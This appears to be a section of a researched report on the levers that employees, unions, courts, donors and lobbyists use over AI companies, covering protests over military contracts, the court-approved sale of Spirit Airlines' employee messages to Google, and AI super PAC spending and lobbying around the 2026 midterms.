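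Google employees' protests against military contracts succeeded in 2018 but failed in 2024. In 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. In May 2024, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, around 5 per cent of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Time reported in August that they had received no meaningful response. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise about weapons.

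The fall in numbers is part of the explanation. Google could easily have replaced 5 per cent of one division, but OpenAI could not have replaced nearly all its staff. Another part is that by 2024 several other laboratories had become willing to sell to armed forces, so an employee who left Google over the issue had fewer places to go, and if Google had refused the work, it would have gone to a competitor.

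The Financial Times reported in spring 2025 that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of the abandoned promise. Unlike an open letter, a union could organise a strike. But when British law compels an employer to recognise a union, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so staff would still need other leverage to influence which customers may use a model.

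In September 2025, Microsoft cut off certain cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit, a partial success for employees who had protested against the company's Israeli contracts for more than a year. Microsoft had dismissed several of the protesters. It acted after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, credited the reporting, so the protests may have mattered mainly by keeping journalists interested.

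The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a brief that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in their personal capacities in March 2026, supporting their competitor Anthropic. The appeals court still ruled for the department. OpenAI revised its own new agreement with the Pentagon within days, adding wording against domestic surveillance, but customers and the press, as well as staff, had criticised the deal.

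### Flight attendants and their old emails

People whose messages become training material normally have no part in the decision. Former employees of Spirit Airlines had an unusual chance to take part after the company stopped flying in May 2026, because a bankrupt company needs a judge's approval to sell its business records. Google won the auction for Spirit's records in August with a bid of $10 million. Mercor, the data supplier, came second with a bid of $7.5 million, according to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*.

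The records included nearly 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. Dividing the entire sale price among them gives less than two cents a message. Google would also get about 30 million lines of code and data from more than 175,000 employee records, according to George Washington University's *Google Buys Spirit Airlines Data to Boost AI Capabilities* (2026). Messages between colleagues are valuable for training AI agents because they show how people get a job done, including the mistakes and corrections that a manual leaves out.

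The sale excluded Spirit's 97.5 million passenger profiles. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) point out in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* that the agreement mentioned consumers' privacy but not employees'. The Association of Flight Attendants found the plan in the bankruptcy papers and objected. According to SiliconANGLE, it argued that the employees' data was more confidential than the customers' but less protected. Judge Sean Lane postponed the sale until 9 September.

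Google had promised to buy only de-identified data, with names and other identifying details removed. But The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* found that the original agreement let Google choose and pay the firm doing this work. The firm also had to preserve the links between records, which it might do by replacing a flight attendant's name with the same code in every message. A model could then learn how she handled a problem from start to finish. But if one message mentioned her move to Detroit and another her knee operation, a former colleague might identify her.

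Several pilots' unions, backed by the airlines' lobby group, also opposed including confidential safety information in the sale, according to ch-aviation's *US unions oppose Spirit-Google safety data sale*. More than 100 members of Congress raised concerns. In October, however, a privacy ombudsman advised the court to approve the sale once passengers' personal information was removed.

On 9 November the union withdrew its objection in return for new terms. Google agreed to exclude health and medical data, drug and alcohol tests, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). An independent assessor, chosen in consultation with the unions, would check the de-identified data. Google also promised not to try to identify anyone and to keep the data confidential in a secure environment (Shepardson, 2026, *Google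 agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale*). Lane approved the sale on 17 November for the original $10 million.

*AFA Wins Data Privacy Protections for Former Spirit Flight Attendants* (2026), from the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, describes the result as historic. The union did win protections that individual employees could hardly have obtained. It had leverage because Spirit's creditors were waiting for their money and every objection gave the judge a reason to postpone. The flight attendants also had an established union with lawyers, which most data workers lack.

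But Google may have given up little through the concessions, because it had said from the start that it did not want personal information, and it still got the messages it wanted for training. The reported terms did not give former employees payment, a right to withdraw their emails or a say in what Google's models learn from them. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy company, told Smalley that somebody always finds a way to connect the details when such a dataset is copied or stolen.

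Because the union withdrew its objection, the settlement also left open the main legal question, whether employees could block such a sale. Experts quoted in Law360's *Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection* said the objection raised novel issues and gave unions an early chance to influence standards. An airline that was still operating could license its staff's emails without going through a bankruptcy court.

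### Levers and outcomes

| Dispute | Who had formal control | Main lever | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | xAI | Access to the system prompt | The remarks stopped the same day |
| Grok, July 2025 | Musk, through xAI | Owner's instructions, then public outrage | xAI withdrew the worst posts within a day, but many answers stayed further right |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Anthropic over the model, the department over its purchases | Blacklisting, then lawsuits | Anthropic lost the work; each side won in one court |
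| OpenAI's board, 2023 | The board | Threat of mass departure | Altman returned within days |
| OpenAI's leaving terms, 2024 | OpenAI's executives | Refusal to sign, and the press | OpenAI dropped the terms in about a week |
| Google DeepMind letter, 2024 | Google | Petition | No known change |
| Spirit Airlines records, 2026 | The bankrupt airline, subject to a judge | Objection in court | The sale went ahead with more protection |

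This table can't be used to estimate success rates, because disputes that become public are not a representative sample. Suppose employees at the laboratories object to 100 decisions in a year. Managers overrule 90 of the objections in private, and the other ten reach the newspapers, where the employees win five. Someone counting news reports would conclude that employees win half their disputes, when they win one in 20. News reports could also understate how often employees win, if managers often give in before anyone contacts a journalist.

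These cases are known because records of them became public. Grok's answers appeared on a social network, and xAI published the instructions behind them. The flight attendants' union could read Spirit's plans because bankruptcy papers are public, and the lawsuits revealed private emails between Amodei and Michael. Some of the most complete victories may have left no public record. Hegseth told Amodei that the department's other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If they accepted "all lawful uses" because they feared the consequences of refusing, the department got the terms it wanted without a dispute.

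## Records of political spending, lobbying and law

American election law makes large political donations fairly easy to find, while private pressure on a company or government may leave no record. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on an election if they don't coordinate with a candidate, must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. AI companies, their executives and their investors spent heavily through super PACs in the November 2026 midterm elections. The reports show what they spent, but it is harder to tell whether the money changed who won or what the winners will do in office.

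### Who gave the money

Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. Federal filings compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* show that the network raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on 50 races. Four people gave about 93 per cent of the money raised. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them.

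Public First, a network founded to oppose Leading the Future, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's parent organisation, the non-profit Public First Action, on condition that none of it be spent on elections. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists another $3.2 million from Anthropic's staff to the network's super PACs. Dario Amodei gave $1 million, and Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in protest in 2024, gave $400,000.

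The condition on Anthropic's gift may have had little effect, since a group with $20 million for public education can spend more of its other money on elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that the non-profit passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs without naming the original donors.

Meta has concentrated on the states, where legislatures have been writing most of the AI laws.

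| Network or committee | Main sources of money | Sum | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | $37.6 million spent | 50 federal races |
| Public First | Anthropic's staff and undisclosed donors | $23.3 million spent before the election | 14 federal races |
| Meta's committees, at least four | Meta | More than $65 million available | Mostly state races |
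| California Leads | Meta and Google | $17 million spent | California's legislature |

The figure for Meta is from The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power*, and some of that money may also appear in the last row.

The networks' own totals are much larger than those in their filings. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The difference may include pledges, as well as money held by an affiliated non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors.

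### Win rates and a baseline

By early July, 25 of the 26 candidates backed by Leading the Future whose primaries were over had won, as had 10 of Public First's 11, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). These win rates are little evidence of the committees' influence without a comparison to how often similar candidates win anyway. AI committees mostly support incumbents, who usually win (Fortune, 2026).

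Citation Needed's *Elections* offers a rough comparison group of 20 candidates who received direct donations from AI companies or executives but no recorded help from an AI super PAC. Fourteen reached a general election that now has a result. All 11 favourites won without super PAC help. The other three, Republicans in seats rated as toss-ups or as leaning towards the Democrats, all lost.

Only 15 of the 19 candidates on the same list won their primaries, which fits that explanation less well. But the four who lost were all running for the Senate, two of them against sitting senators or for open seats, and the list is too short to show that super PAC money decided the results.

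Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future, built an impressive record largely by backing favourites. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counts 74 wins in 74 races where Fairshake's candidate was the favourite and 10 wins in 18 competitive races.

The November losses should be read with the same caution. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that the side backed by crypto and AI committees had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the election. The committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those twelve races, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money in a single Senate race in Ohio. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in late October that AI committees had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested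 general elections, whereas the two main networks had put $50.7 million into primaries.

Leading the Future's main exception was South Carolina, where it spent $5.2 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Data centres may have hurt Graham, but Republicans in close races were in trouble regardless of who paid for their advertisements. Democrats took at least six other Senate seats that night, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 House seats (Friedman (2026), in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*).

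### Contests inside one party

Elections between members of the same party are more informative, because a national swing towards one party doesn't affect them. Among these, the AI industry spent the most on the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, the state legislator Alex Bores, had helped write the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, and Public First spent at least $13.2 million for him.

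Bores lost, although the AI committee supporting him had outspent the one opposing him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had been the favourite and had benefited from a $10 million contribution from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future therefore got the defeat it had paid for, but the winner didn't share its views and held much of the same position as Bores, whom Anthropic's side had backed.

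Technology companies did better in California. Wolffe (2026) reports in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* that almost all the Democrats they favoured for the state legislature won, many against union-backed opponents. In one district, the labour leader Ada Briceño led her nearest Democratic rival, Mark Pulido, in her campaign's own polling. Outside groups then spent $9.2 million in under two months attacking her and promoting him. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. Pulido got through the primary and won the seat.

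This is probably the best evidence that technology money changed results in 2026, but it is incomplete. A candidate's own poll may overstate her support, and Airbnb and Larsen have interests besides AI. Voters also may not have known that AI regulation was at stake. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that researchers collected more than 175 advertisements paid for with AI money and found that most didn't discuss AI as an issue.

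### What research says campaign money buys

Candidates who spend more usually win, but donors also prefer to give to likely winners. In 1994 the economist Steven Levitt tried to separate these effects by studying congressional races in which the same two candidates had faced each other more than once. The candidates' personal appeal stayed roughly constant while their spending changed. He estimated that a candidate who doubled her spending could expect to gain only about 1 per cent of the vote, enough to decide only a close race.

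In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate of its effect on how people vote in a general election was zero. Voters already know which party they prefer, and campaign contact rarely changes that. Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels give voters no guidance. The 2026 results fit this pattern fairly well, since technology money seems to have had the most effect in California's contests between Democrats.

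Donors may care more about what happens after the election. In an earlier experiment, Kalla and Broockman worked with a campaigning group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told some offices that local constituents would attend and others that donors would. Senior officials were available three to four times as often for donors. The experiment measured only access, so it doesn't show whether any official then changed a vote.

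Influence over which bills get introduced is even harder to measure. Leading the Future paid for one campaign against Bores, but every legislator thinking of sponsoring a similar bill could see how it had hurt him. Some may have chosen to work on something else, which no filing would record. The threat of such a campaign works only while legislators believe it, though, and the November elections probably weakened it. White makes this point about Fairshake, whose leverage in Congress depends largely on fear. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

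A win rate is a poor measure of the industry's political power, whether it is 96 per cent in July or 25 per cent in November. A better test would compare how legislators who received the money, or feared it would be spent against them, treated AI bills with how similar colleagues did, but most of the winners have not yet voted in the new Congress.

### Lobbyists

In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had a combined 307 federal lobbyists, according to The Reform Compass, or more than one for every two members of Congress. Many of them also work on subjects such as tax, privacy and competition, so the number overstates the effort devoted to AI.

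The specialist laboratories at first spent much less on lobbying than their larger competitors. In 2024 OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000. Meta reported about $24 million. Together, the two laboratories spent about a tenth as much as Meta, and less than a third of what Leading the Future later spent against Bores alone. They still had little difficulty getting meetings, which suggests that officials wanted to hear from them for reasons other than money. One reason may be that few people outside the laboratories know what the next model will be able to do.

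### From company position to final text

New York's RAISE Act became law, but in a form more favorable to AI companies than the version the legislature passed in 2025. That version set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, which brought the law closer to California's. Leading the Future supported the final text but still spent millions against Bores because he had wanted the stronger version. It is unclear how much the companies influenced the changes, because Hochul could have had her own reasons for wanting rules that matched California's.

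The campaign to override state laws has gone worse for the companies behind it. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from differing state rules. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban as too blunt. In July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. State officials and child-safety groups had also opposed the ban, so Anthropic can claim little credit for its defeat.

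Supporters of overriding state AI laws tried again that December with a defence bill and failed. President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. The order can put pressure on states but cannot repeal their laws. By July 2026, CNBC reported, Republicans in Congress had failed several times to override state laws, though Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, still called doing so the foundation of anything they would do.

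The two networks disagree less than their spending suggests about whether a federal law should override state laws. The dispute is over how strict the federal law must be before states give up their own. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC that he could accept a national law that overrode state ones if it was comprehensive. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, described bipartisan opposition to "preempting with nothing".

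On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to be licensed, which would probably leave laboratories freer to choose their own testers. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If that rule had applied to export controls in June, the Commerce Department would have had to go to court before forcing Fable 5 off the market.

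The draft would also override some state laws, even though Anthropic had given $20 million to a group that opposes this without adequate federal safeguards. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. There is no final text to compare with the draft, so the episode shows only that Anthropic could get a proposal to legislators before the public knew about it, and that critics could make the company reconsider once they had read it.

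### Opposition that money has not removed

Leading the Future has had more difficulty with the public than with any rival committee. In November, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan. Leading the Future had created a separate committee, Building the Future, to support candidates who favoured data centres. The new committee spent $2.5 million and began advertising only in mid-October. Opposition to data centres could constrain AI laboratories more than a reporting law would, because laboratories need data centres to house their chips.

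Unions could give that opposition money and organisation, but they disagree about AI. Mills Rodrigo (2026) explains in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that data centres have provided steady work for electricians, carpenters and plumbers while other private construction has shrunk. Construction unions have fought proposals to halt building, and their national federation agreed a training partnership with OpenAI in March. The American Federation of Teachers is working with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. The president of a union for office workers, by contrast, wants labour to unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible. Each position makes sense for the union's own members, but the disagreement leaves most of the visible resistance to local residents.

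Public criticism by experts does not necessarily hurt an AI laboratory financially. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also objected that in February it had dropped its promises to pause development unilaterally. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) lists Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signers, who ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week. Anthropic's shares still rose 17 per cent on their first day of trading, according to the Associated Press. Investors had either already allowed for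 the criticism in the share price or didn't expect it to affect profits.

Large political donations may not prevent a government from restricting an AI company. The Brockmans gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting President Trump, in addition to their donations to Leading the Future. Trump's administration still got OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026. It made this request of OpenAI but issued an order to Anthropic, whose staff had financed the other side, though the Brockmans' donation may have had nothing to do with the difference.
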